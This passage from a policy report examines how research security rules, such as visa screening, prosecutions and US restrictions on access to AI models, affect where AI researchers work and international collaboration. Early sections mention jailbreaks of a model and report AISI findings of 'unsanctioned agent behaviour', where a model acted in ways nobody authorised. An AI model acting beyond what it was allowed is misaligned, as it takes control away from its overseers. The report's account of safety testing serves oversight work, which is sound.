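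The government feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) and use them to attack computer systems, a serious concern with a model that is good at finding software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so, but the government did not publish evidence to settle the dispute.

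Harvard Law Review raises a broader legal objection to the letter, which covered foreign nationals from every country but relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries. The letter also did not explain what the military use was. Under BIS's earlier guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Fable users never saw the weights or source code. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued for similar reasons that the letter might not restrict chatbot access at all.

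The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving access to the model starts to look like exporting it slowly. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. That seems the better reading of the existing rules, but it is a weaker argument against a new law written for AI models, which Congress could pass.

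Legion, a legal AI start-up, challenged the order in court on 23 June. It said the restriction had disrupted its business because its developers in Canada lost access to Fable, according to SC Media UK. Any Canadian safety researcher testing Fable through an ordinary account also lost access.

The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June it relaxed the controls, and the usual users of both models regained access worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. A shared scale could help outside testers, who have no agreed way to show that a flaw is minor.

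### The British committee's warning

A week later, on 7 July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026), a report on Britain's place in international research. The committee warned that UK scientists could lose access "at a whim" to important foreign technology, including AI, space and quantum computing, as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported.

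Two US restrictions prompted the AI part of the report: the order on Fable and Mythos, and a limit on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that was still in force when the report came out. The Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 9 July, after twelve days, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

Neither restriction targeted Britain, and both were brief. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so many projects could probably have continued with those. But a safety evaluation is usually about one model, and results for an older one are a poor substitute. If a team loses access halfway through a study of how Fable responds to jailbreaks, it cannot finish the study on another model. No one appears to have counted the studies that the two restrictions interrupted, so the warning is based more on what the US government showed it could do than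 on measured harm to British science.

The committee wanted ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and wider alliances. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the government had refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities it wants Britain to control itself. A list would show adversaries where the country is weak, but without one, universities cannot tell which foreign tools the government plans to replace. Building a British equivalent of Fable would be very expensive. For safety testing, a dependable agreement on access to American models would be cheaper and more useful, because testers need to find the dangers in those models.

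### Testing models before release

Britain already had an informal arrangement of this kind. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests leading companies' models before release, and the companies take part voluntarily. AISI was among the organisations that tried to break Fable's safeguards before its June launch. Anthropic said the June order barred access for every foreign national, and it mentioned no exception for safety testers.

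The next disruption was aimed more directly at testing. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the same time, so American companies had not shut it out altogether.

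Later that month, it became public that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the government wanted to be sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This reasoning has some merit, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous to everyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional tester adds another place it could leak from.

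The objection is that waiting in a queue can use up the time for testing. Developers often have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. If American officials take most of that time, British testers may find a serious flaw only after the public has the model. British testers may also notice things that others miss. AISI had recently published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, meaning that the model acted on its own in ways nobody had authorised.

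On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers can again give AISI early access without defying the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the original request had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1 (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). In its launch announcement, Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners.

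As reported, the reversal allows companies to share models with AISI but does not require them to, and the US government could reverse course again. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, had called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The October decision counts against that forecast, at least for now. The EU's cybersecurity agency has had more trouble getting access than AISI. After months of talks, it began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about five months after the model's first limited release. Anthropic had already launched the model's successor by then.

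## Have the rules changed where AI researchers study and work?

Security measures have probably discouraged some Chinese scientists from studying in the United States and made others think about leaving, but the evidence for this covers science as a whole. In AI, nearly all the leading Chinese researchers who were already in the US have stayed, while more of those who came after them have built careers in China. Nobody has measured how much the rules contributed to this shift toward China.

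### Where leading AI researchers work

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. That means that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 11 moved in the latest year, down from about 55 the year before. About half of the total drop happened in that one year.

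The United States still has more AI talent than any other country. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the index takes its count of AI authors and inventors from Zeki, a firm that tracks them outside China. Zeki counted 220,520 in the US in 2025 and 50,460 in second-placed India. If the migration figure also comes from Zeki, it is a poor measure of moves from China, the country that research security rules mostly target.

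Conference records are better for that purpose. In 2020 the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the US and China, published a tracker of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. The tracker recorded where 675 authors took their first degree, as a rough proxy for nationality, and where they worked. The institute repeated this for the 2022 conference. Most of the figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The 38% in the last row comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

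| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Authors working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Share of authors at US institutions with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |

The US share of authors fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, but people with a Chinese first degree and an American employer or university remained about 16% of all authors (27% of 59% in 2019 and 38% of 42% in 2022). The share who had studied in China and also worked there grew. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution also had a Chinese first degree, close to 60% of Chinese-educated authors were working in China by 2022, up from 37% in 2019. These are rough estimates from rounded figures. The steady 16% can also hide a drop in new arrivals, because people who came years ago continue to publish.

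Sheehan and Zhuang then traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at US institutions. Of these, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Among those still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

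That is about what one would have expected before the tensions began. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that through 2018 nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the US stayed for at least five years. The Carnegie follow-up has no comparison group, such as Indian or French researchers. It also covers only people who were already successful in 2019, which leaves out, for example, a student in Beijing who never applied to an American university.

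### American visas and prosecutions

The US government began tightening visas for Chinese students in 2018, when the State Department cut visas for some graduate students in high-tech fields from five years to one. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long renewal delays after that, which left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. The government also discussed banning Chinese students entirely.

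The main formal restriction is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the US for graduate study or research if they have worked for, studied at or taken money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. In September 2020 the State Department said it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. President Biden kept the proclamation in force.

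Unlike Canada's grant policy, the proclamation counts past ties, so a graduate of the Harbin Institute of Technology would probably not get an American student visa. The US government has never published a list of the institutions the proclamation covers, so an applicant from a large civilian university with some defence contracts has to guess whether it applies to them.

Later US policy has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Within months President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students could come. The peak was 372,000 in 2019, according to a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint (Simon, 2026). In August 2025 the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, across all nationalities, and attributed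 most of the revocations to crimes and overstays. No official count seems to separate out AI students, or even research security cases.

Prosecutions frightened people who already had visas. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. It brought some cases about stolen trade secrets, but it became best known for charging academics with hiding from American funders that they had Chinese jobs or money. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his ties to a university in Wuhan.

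The US Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in the cases but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. Wu (2024), in *Tensions of the Endless Frontier*, concludes that it produced no concrete results beyond alarm about civil rights. That is an overstatement, because the programme did lead to convictions. However, many of the cases against academics collapsed, and none of the best-known ones concerned AI.

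### Screening in Canada and the UK

Immigration officers, not Canada's grant rules, determine who gets a visa. Border and intelligence agencies advise the officers, who can refuse an applicant they reasonably believe may engage in espionage. In December 2023 the Federal Court upheld such a refusal for Yuekang Li, a graduate of Beihang University who had a doctoral place in engineering at the University of Waterloo. The officer reasoned that the Chinese government might pressure Li to pass on knowledge, although nobody alleged that Li had spied. The court accepted a broad definition of espionage that included passing on knowledge under such pressure.

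An old tie that does not count under the grant policy can therefore still lead to a visa refusal. Iranian graduate students have gone to court too, mostly over how long screening takes. Canada does not appear to publish figures on refusals or delays by field of research, so it is impossible to say how many AI researchers it has turned away.

The UK publishes much more. Officials there refused 13 people in 2016 under ATAS, the UK's clearance scheme for foreign students and researchers. Devlin (2023) reported in the Guardian that refusals rose to 128 in 2020, 951 in 2021 and 1,104 in 2022. The UK government's export control report for 2023 shows a further rise, and its report for 2025 shows a fall.

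| Decisions | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Students approved | 27,595 | 23,999 |
| Students refused | 1,237 (4.3%) | 997 (4.0%) |
| Researchers approved | 5,250 | 4,371 |
| Researchers refused | 446 (7.8%) | 346 (7.3%) |

Researchers are nearly twice as likely as students to fail officials' checks, perhaps partly because they tend to have longer records and do more advanced work.

At least part of the jump after 2020 came from many more people having to apply, so it does not show that officials became ten times as strict. The government widened the scheme to all advanced conventional military technology, which by Devlin's account takes in most of physics, engineering and computer science. It also extended the checks to employed researchers in 2021. It is hard to say how many more people applied, because the reported totals evidently do not all count the same thing. A minister told MPs in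 January 2026 that applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to 35,000 in the previous year (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But another minister had reported over 49,000 for 2022, and according to the 2023 report, which lists about 34,500 decisions, applications were similar to the year before.

Delays also look rarer in official figures than in universities' complaints. The Foreign Office received 33,945 applications between January and mid-November 2025, and 670, or 2%, took longer than 30 working days. Both accounts can be true, because the slow cases are probably concentrated among advanced researchers, and because a student who applies late can miss the start of term even when officials meet their target.

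None of these figures is specific to AI. The government also declines to break them down by nationality, saying in a written answer that the scheme is "country-agnostic" (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023). Devlin asked universities instead. At those that answered, including Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial, most of the people refused were Chinese.

### What researchers have measured across science

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to measure how American tensions with China affected where scientists trained and worked. It uses data from CVs and publications. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change among ethnically Chinese scientists and subtracts the change among a comparison group over the same years. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of university jobs.

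In relative terms, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, puts the drop in enrolment at about 3.7%, which fits the study only if it means percentage points, or roughly four fewer students in every hundred. In the first version of the paper, the economists also found that the students became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, so some of those discouraged by the US may have ended up in Canadian and British laboratories.

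Scientists already in the US were affected too. The revised paper estimates that productivity among ethnically Chinese researchers fell by 8–11% and that their rate of exit was 10% higher. The earlier version put the productivity loss at up to 6%, according to Fortune (2024), so this estimate depends a good deal on how the loss is measured. The estimate for doctoral enrolment is more trustworthy because it hardly changed from the earlier version's 16%.

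Fortune reports that the enrolment result covers 2016 to 2019, before Proclamation 10043, the 2021 presidential memorandum on disclosure and Canada's list. Of the measures described here, only the shorter visas and the first year of the China Initiative fall within that period. Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy alone cannot explain the pattern and that it points to a chilling effect "driven by perceived hostility". If they are right, repealing a rule might not bring the students back.

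A second study, *Caught in the crossfire* (2023) by Xie, Lin and colleagues, questioned scientists directly. It also used the affiliations on more than 200 million papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who had moved from an American institution to a foreign one. Departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy.

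A survey of scientists of Chinese descent in the US received 1,304 replies. Of those who replied, 72% felt unsafe, over a third felt unwelcome, 61% had considered leaving the country, and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. The last figure is the most relevant to research security, because a scientist who stops applying no longer has to fill in the disclosure forms or risk prosecution for an error in them, and the government no longer gets the information about foreign ties that the forms collect.

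But frightened people had more reason to answer the survey, and without replies from other scientists we cannot tell how many of them had also thought of leaving. Considering a move also takes little commitment, and the same summary reports that most of the China-born scientists intended to stay. The departure figures are stronger evidence because they record what people did. However, Xie and colleagues describe a steady increase in returns to China, and a trend that was already rising would have produced more departures after 2018 even without any prosecutions.

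Neither study is about AI, and there are reasons to expect smaller effects in that field. Nearly half of the Chinese researchers in the Carnegie sample who stayed work for companies, where pay is very high and they don't need federal grants. But AI is among the technologies that officials worry about most, so a Chinese student of machine learning may expect more suspicion than a student of botany. Still, 87% stayed, so the attractions of American AI seem to have outweighed the suspicion, at least for established researchers.

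### Other reasons to stay in China

The growth of China's AI industry is the hardest explanation to rule out. A decade ago, China had few places to do leading AI research. Now Chinese companies train models that American start-ups build on, and a Tsinghua graduate can join one of these companies without moving abroad or working in a second language. These jobs mainly attract Chinese researchers, so comparing Chinese researchers with other nationalities, as Flynn and colleagues do, does not control for them. They could account for a good part of the shift in the NeurIPS figures between 2019 and 2022.

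In February 2020 the US responded to Covid-19 by barring foreigners who had recently been in China, and China restricted arrivals the next month. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in late 2025 there were still less than 30% as many daily flights between the two countries as before the pandemic. This disruption makes the second NeurIPS sample and the later departures in the Xie study harder to interpret, but it cannot explain a drop in doctoral enrolment between 2016 and 2019.

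**General immigration policy** is the explanation that best fits the collapse in the AI Index's latest year. The index counts people of many nationalities, whereas research security measures mostly affect Chinese and Iranian citizens. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. The fee discourages AI engineers regardless of nationality and is unrelated to research security.

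In Britain, too, ordinary visa policy affects many more people than security checks do. Times Higher Education's *International master’s students on the up but visa refusals rise* (2026) reports that the Home Office refused 18,434 study visas in 2025, or 4.1%, the highest rate since 2016. ATAS refused 997 students that year. Study visas were 31% below their 2022 peak. Yet ICEF Monitor, which covers student recruitment, reports that Chinese applicants have become even more likely to get a study visa. City AM's *Skilled tech visa applications fall again despite AI talent push* reports that applications for skilled technology visas have also fallen, despite British measures to attract AI talent. Most of those applicants would never have dealt with a research security office.

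*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. China has long held the passports of some academics and state employees, but the focus on AI and the inclusion of private companies are new. China had also barred the co-founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought for $2 billion, from leaving the country.

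The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the requirement an informal exit ban without judicial review, and suggests that it could grow to cover several thousand researchers. New Chinese regulations also give the government a formal power to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control rules in a way that may endanger the country's technological security. This ban has no fixed time limit, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*.

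These limits came too late to have affected any of the figures above, but they will make the same statistics harder to interpret from 2026 onwards. If fewer Chinese AI researchers come to American conferences or universities next year, American visa officers or Chinese passport officers could be responsible, and a count of arrivals will not show which. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie's China centre, doubts that the limits will work, because "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

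### Fewer secrets within reach, or more talent for a rival

Turning a researcher away keeps that person from whatever they would have learned. The British minister who defended ATAS in January 2026 said, "Once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered." The worry is reasonable, because a doctoral student picks up methods, unpublished results and a feel for what fails, none of which appears in a paper. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank with hawkish views on China, found hundreds of scientists from military-linked Chinese universities doing research in Britain on subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction. It did not accuse them of theft, but its finding concerns their opportunity to acquire sensitive knowledge, which screening can reduce.

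Some American-trained researchers have also helped to build China's AI industry. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The Washington Times (2025) described a survey of US-trained leaders in Chinese AI, including the head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who had worked for Microsoft's Asian research arm and Facebook. Of the ten researchers in the Carnegie sample who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

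These careers can be used to support opposite policies. A security official would see Yang as someone America trained for a competitor, while a critic of the rules would see someone America should have tried harder to keep. The stay rate helps in choosing between these policies. If nine in ten Chinese doctoral graduates in AI remain for years, and the United States refuses ten typical applicants, it loses about nine long-term researchers and prevents about one from going home with American training. Most of those nine would presumably do their research in China or a third country instead.

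That calculation is a persuasive argument against broad bans but a weaker one against narrow bans. It assumes that refused applicants are as likely to stay as the average, but an officer from a Chinese military academy, whose employer expects them back, is much less likely to. It also counts all researchers equally, although one returnee with access to a company's training methods might matter more than nine who publish everything. People who stay can pass on secrets too, but nationality is a poor guide to who will. Wu points out that the biggest leak from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, came from a British national.

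Simon argues that limits on Chinese students weaken American science more than Chinese science, because the American system depends on attracting and keeping foreigners. This is plausible for AI, since many top researchers at US institutions have Chinese degrees. But no study has compared the researchers lost with the secrets protected. The secrets protected are especially hard to measure, because nobody knows what a refused student would have taken home.

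### AI safety researchers

None of these datasets separates AI safety researchers from the rest. Some NeurIPS authors work on safety, but a sample of 100 Chinese researchers would contain too few of them to reveal a trend. ATAS records a subject code, but a computer science code covers students working on AI safety as well as those working on making models faster. Someone could repeat the Carnegie exercise with researchers who publish on interpretability or dangerous-capability testing, although it would miss company staff who do not publish.

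Such a count would also need more careful interpretation than a count of chip designers. A rival gains an advantage when a specialist in training methods leaves California for Beijing, but if the specialist works on preventing models from helping with bioweapons, the next open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory may be safer for everyone, including Americans. American safety teams would still lose a researcher, who may well know training methods too.

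## Have the rules reduced joint research between countries?

Joint research between the United States and China in sensitive technologies has declined since 2019, and American security measures probably caused part of the decline. The most careful evidence comes from the life sciences, where the measures seem to have hurt the work of many scientists who had not been investigated. There is less evidence on AI, and some of it conflicts. The UK evidence consists mostly of academics' reports about themselves, and Canada's main policy is too recent to have affected publications much.

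### Why a share can fall while the count rises

Researchers usually measure international collaboration by counting papers whose authors list institutions in more than one country. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) examined papers with at least one author in China, using Scopus, a large index of research publications. The first two rows below are Wagner's counts, and the other two are calculated from them.

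| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers with an author in China | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Papers with no foreign co-author | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Joint papers | 140,000 | 230,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of the total | 23% | 18% |

The joint share fell because purely Chinese papers more than doubled, while joint papers rose by almost two-thirds. The fall therefore does not show that Chinese scientists gave up foreign partners. (Wagner puts the growth in total output at 54%, which must be a slip, since these counts imply 117%.)

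In American medical research, by contrast, the share of papers with a foreign co-author fell slightly while their number fell sharply. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* covers papers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US. The share with a foreign co-author fell from 34.1% in 2018 to 31.9% in 2023. The number of such papers fell by 27.8% between 2021 and 2023 alone, because the total number of NIH-funded papers fell.

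Wagner also found that between 2018 and 2022 the share of Chinese papers that were joint work fell in all 20 fields with usable data. It fell by only three to six percentage points in computer science, engineering and other fields with obvious military uses, but by eight to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If the rules had mainly scared people away from sensitive work, one would expect the reverse. Wagner concludes that researchers accepted the extra trouble to keep their most valuable partners and ended weaker partnerships.

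That may be right, but the comparison is a weak test, because a field where half of all papers are joint can lose more percentage points than one where a fifth are. Wagner also reports that the joint share in computer science rose from 2008 to 2022 as a whole, so it must have gained more before 2018 than it lost afterwards. The share therefore began to fall at about the time American pressure began, even if other fields fell further. Wagner does not estimate the policies' effect.

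The Scopus figures also combine all of China's foreign partners, so the totals would stay the same if a computer scientist in Beijing replaced a colleague in Boston with one in Singapore. Figures for pairs of countries are more useful here. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), uses data from the institute's tracker of critical technologies. It reports that joint research between the US and China in these technologies grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, though the US is still China's largest research partner. ASPI attributes the decline partly to policies such as the China Initiative. The timing fits that explanation, but the pandemic could explain it almost as well.

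A Times Higher Education headline reads *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China*. That share may be about what China's size would predict, since more than a quarter of the world's research takes place there, according to Coe in *UUKi and the British Council consolidate what we know about UK-China research*. The figure is for a single date, so it cannot show whether British rules have affected collaboration.

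### American scientists with Chinese collaborators

In August 2018 NIH director Francis Collins wrote to American universities calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases covered 214 scientists from at least 93 institutions, and 90% involved money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

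*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) estimates how the investigations affected research by comparing scientists exposed to them with similar scientists who were not. It uses difference-in-differences, the method Flynn and colleagues used to study student mobility.

The study compared an exposed group of 35,140 life scientists in the US who had published with a co-author in China between 2010 and 2014 with a comparison group of 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. Because everyone in both groups had foreign partners, a general obstacle to international work should have affected both.

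| Average yearly citations per scientist | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had co-authors in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Had other foreign co-authors | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

Average citations fell steeply in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them. The comparison group's average fell to 42% of its earlier level. If the exposed group's average had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 161 citations. It was 147, about 9% lower, which is a rough estimate of the effect.

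After adjusting for factors such as earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at 10.5% of citations. Output in PubMed, an index of medical and life science papers, fell by only 2.1%.

The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the investigations. This cannot be proved, but they did move in parallel beforehand, and the gap opened only after 2018.

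The 214 known cases equal less than 1% of the exposed group's size, so those scientists alone could hardly have caused a 10% drop in the group's average. Scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations also fared no worse than those elsewhere. The effect seems to have spread to people who had only heard about the cases.

Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how the rules may reduce joint research. The NIH had suspended funding for two of them, one of whom almost completely shut down their laboratory. Others knew they could legally keep both their Chinese partners and their federal grants, but they feared any mistake in reporting would bring intense scrutiny, and they had to keep asking administrators about rules that kept changing. Some felt they had to choose between US funding and their Chinese colleagues. This is a chilling effect in the strict sense, because the rules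 permitted the work. Twelve interviews can explain how the effect works, but they can't establish how common it is.

The 10% figure measures a fall in citations, not in partnerships. Jia and colleagues did find that the exposed group's papers with China declined and that papers with other countries did not make up for the loss. But they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists sharply reduced their citations of American research in general. Scientists with Chinese co-authors presumably had more Chinese readers to lose, so part of the 10% may reflect a smaller audience for work that was just as good.

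### Chinese researchers with American co-authors

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, used Scopus to follow Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative began in November 2018. After it began, the average quality of these researchers' publications and of their co-authors fell.

The China Initiative did not forbid joint papers. In the 2023 version of the study, Aghion and colleagues write that in practice it made joint projects more complicated to administer and funding for them harder to get. They also found in that version that the Chinese researchers moved away from American co-authors and towards more basic research.

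Whether this counts as harm depends on the purpose of the policy. An official who wants to slow a rival's progress could regard weaker Chinese papers as a success, and could say the same of a shift towards basic research, which export laws treat as the least sensitive kind. Jia and colleagues found that the fields with the largest estimated losses from the investigations also grew more slowly after 2018, relative to 48 other countries, in both China and the United States. The relationship was somewhat stronger for China, which is mild evidence that China lost more. However, this is a correlation across fields, and it concerns numbers of papers, which are a poor measure of military or economic strength.

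Some of the apparent decline in joint work may also come from changes in how scientists report their affiliations. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports a drop between 2016 and 2021 in authors who listed institutions in both China and the US, and treats it as direct evidence of political tension. A single author with both affiliations can make a paper count as international. If that author stops listing the Chinese post, a paper that would have counted as joint work no longer does, even though the research is unchanged. If the author actually gives up the post, a disclosure rule has had roughly the effect its designers wanted.

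### Refused projects and projects nobody proposed

In the year to March 2024, Canadian funders refused only four partnership applications on security grounds. Official statistics like this mostly record officials' decisions, so they can miss projects that end in other ways.

| What happens | What outsiders can count |
|---|---|
| The funder refuses the grant on security grounds | One refusal |
| The university rejects the partner before anyone applies | Usually nothing |
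| The team drops the partner and wins the grant | One successful application |
| Two researchers decide not to pursue an idea | Nothing |

The third row is the most misleading because it counts a lost collaboration as a success. British figures can miss lost collaborations too. The UK government's advice team, RCAT, reports more than 3,800 contacts with institutions, but university staff raised most of its cases themselves, so the team would not hear about a partnership that an academic quietly dropped.

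Wagner also points out that a partnership prevented by fear produces no paper. Researchers therefore can't see any single lost project in publication records, but they can detect such losses across a group. If an exposed group publishes fewer joint papers than expected from a comparison group, the shortfall includes projects that never began. The shortfall appears slowly because research takes years to publish, so Jia and colleagues think their estimates may understate the long-run damage.

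Canada's list of Named Research Organizations would allow an unusually good test of whether the rules reduce joint research. The policy has applied since May 2024, so a team that won a grant in 2025 might publish its main results in 2027. A study could then compare Canadian papers written with listed universities, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology, and with unlisted ones, such as Tsinghua. If only the Harbin papers declined, researchers would have followed the policy as written. If the Tsinghua papers also declined relative to papers with, say, Japanese universities, that would suggest the policy had discouraged work it permits, provided that nothing else had changed for Tsinghua.

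In the UK, a University of Manchester study by Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li linked tighter security to a chilling effect, Times Higher Education reported in September 2026. According to the university's *New UKRI-Funded Project to examine academic awareness of Research Security Risks* (2025), the researchers wanted to know how aware academics were of research security, and whether geopolitics and new security measures were changing their collaborations. The academics they asked were critical of the tighter measures.

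The team found its participants through joint publications, so it probably missed people who gave up on foreign partners early or never looked for any. But academics with foreign colleagues have the most to lose from new rules and may judge them harshly. The project's backers also had interests on both sides. UK Research and Innovation, which funded it, runs its own security checks, while Universities UK International, which supported it, promotes universities' work abroad.

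Security specialists answer academics' complaints by suggesting that academics underestimate the danger. The guest commentary for RUSI cites an analysis in which only a minority of academics saw research as under threat. If the specialists are right, academics will tend to call reasonable precautions excessive. This is a fair objection to academics' opinion of the rules, but it doesn't cast much doubt on their reports of what they themselves stopped doing.

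### Intended losses, the pandemic and China's own rules

Governments want some joint projects to end. On 30 September 2026, the British security minister told academics to "end all arrangements" with the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 said that more than 100 academics with UK links had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute, according to the Associated Press's *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute that MI5 brands* (2026). Some of the projects concerned AI and cyber security. If all of them stop, as the government wants, the number of joint papers may fall.

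A simple count of papers gives the loss of a risky project the same weight as the loss of a harmless one. A better study would separate partners by risk. The closest existing evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who found losses across most universities and many fields, including fields with little connection to national security. The damage went well beyond the likely targets, at least in American life science.

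The effects of the pandemic are harder to separate from those of the rules, since it began little more than a year after the NIH investigations did. Jia and colleagues found that the decline started in 2019, that leaving out papers about Covid made no difference, and that losses were larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. The pandemic would not obviously produce that last pattern. But a paper published in 2019 gets many of its citations in 2020 and 2021, so the early start does not rule out the pandemic as a cause. China also kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, longer than most other countries, which made visits harder for the exposed group than for the comparison group. The pandemic probably can't explain the whole effect, but it may have enlarged it.

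China's government has also restricted joint research. Regulations that took effect in July 2019 require official approval for much foreign research that uses Chinese human genetic material. This complicates the NIH study's findings, because the regulations restricted biomedical work with China in the first year that the study's exposed group fell behind. They would be a poor explanation for losses in a field such as materials engineering, which uses no such samples.

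Two broader laws, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, followed in late 2021. Under these laws and their implementing rules, an organisation in China needs a government security assessment before it can send abroad large amounts of personal data or data that officials class as important. The laws came too late to explain the declines of 2019 and 2020, but they affect any later comparison. If a British team wanted conversation logs from a Chinese company to study how chatbots treat distressed users, the company might be unable to share them however relaxed the British rules were, and the team might not ask.

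Beijing's attitude has changed on more than data. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes the belief that scientific exchange threatens national security as a problem in both countries. A Quincy Institute brief notes that China's five-year plan for 2016–20 had a separate programme for international cooperation in science and technology, but neither plan since has had a separate section on it. The brief warns against concluding that Beijing has lost interest. Still, a Chinese professor who turns down an American partner may be responding to signals from either government.

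Fewer Americans are also in a position to start joint projects. Chen (2026) reports in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* that the number studying in China fell from about 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000, mostly undergraduates on short programmes. Some future collaborators will therefore never meet, and adding or repealing grant rules would do little to change that in the short run.

### From medical laboratories to AI

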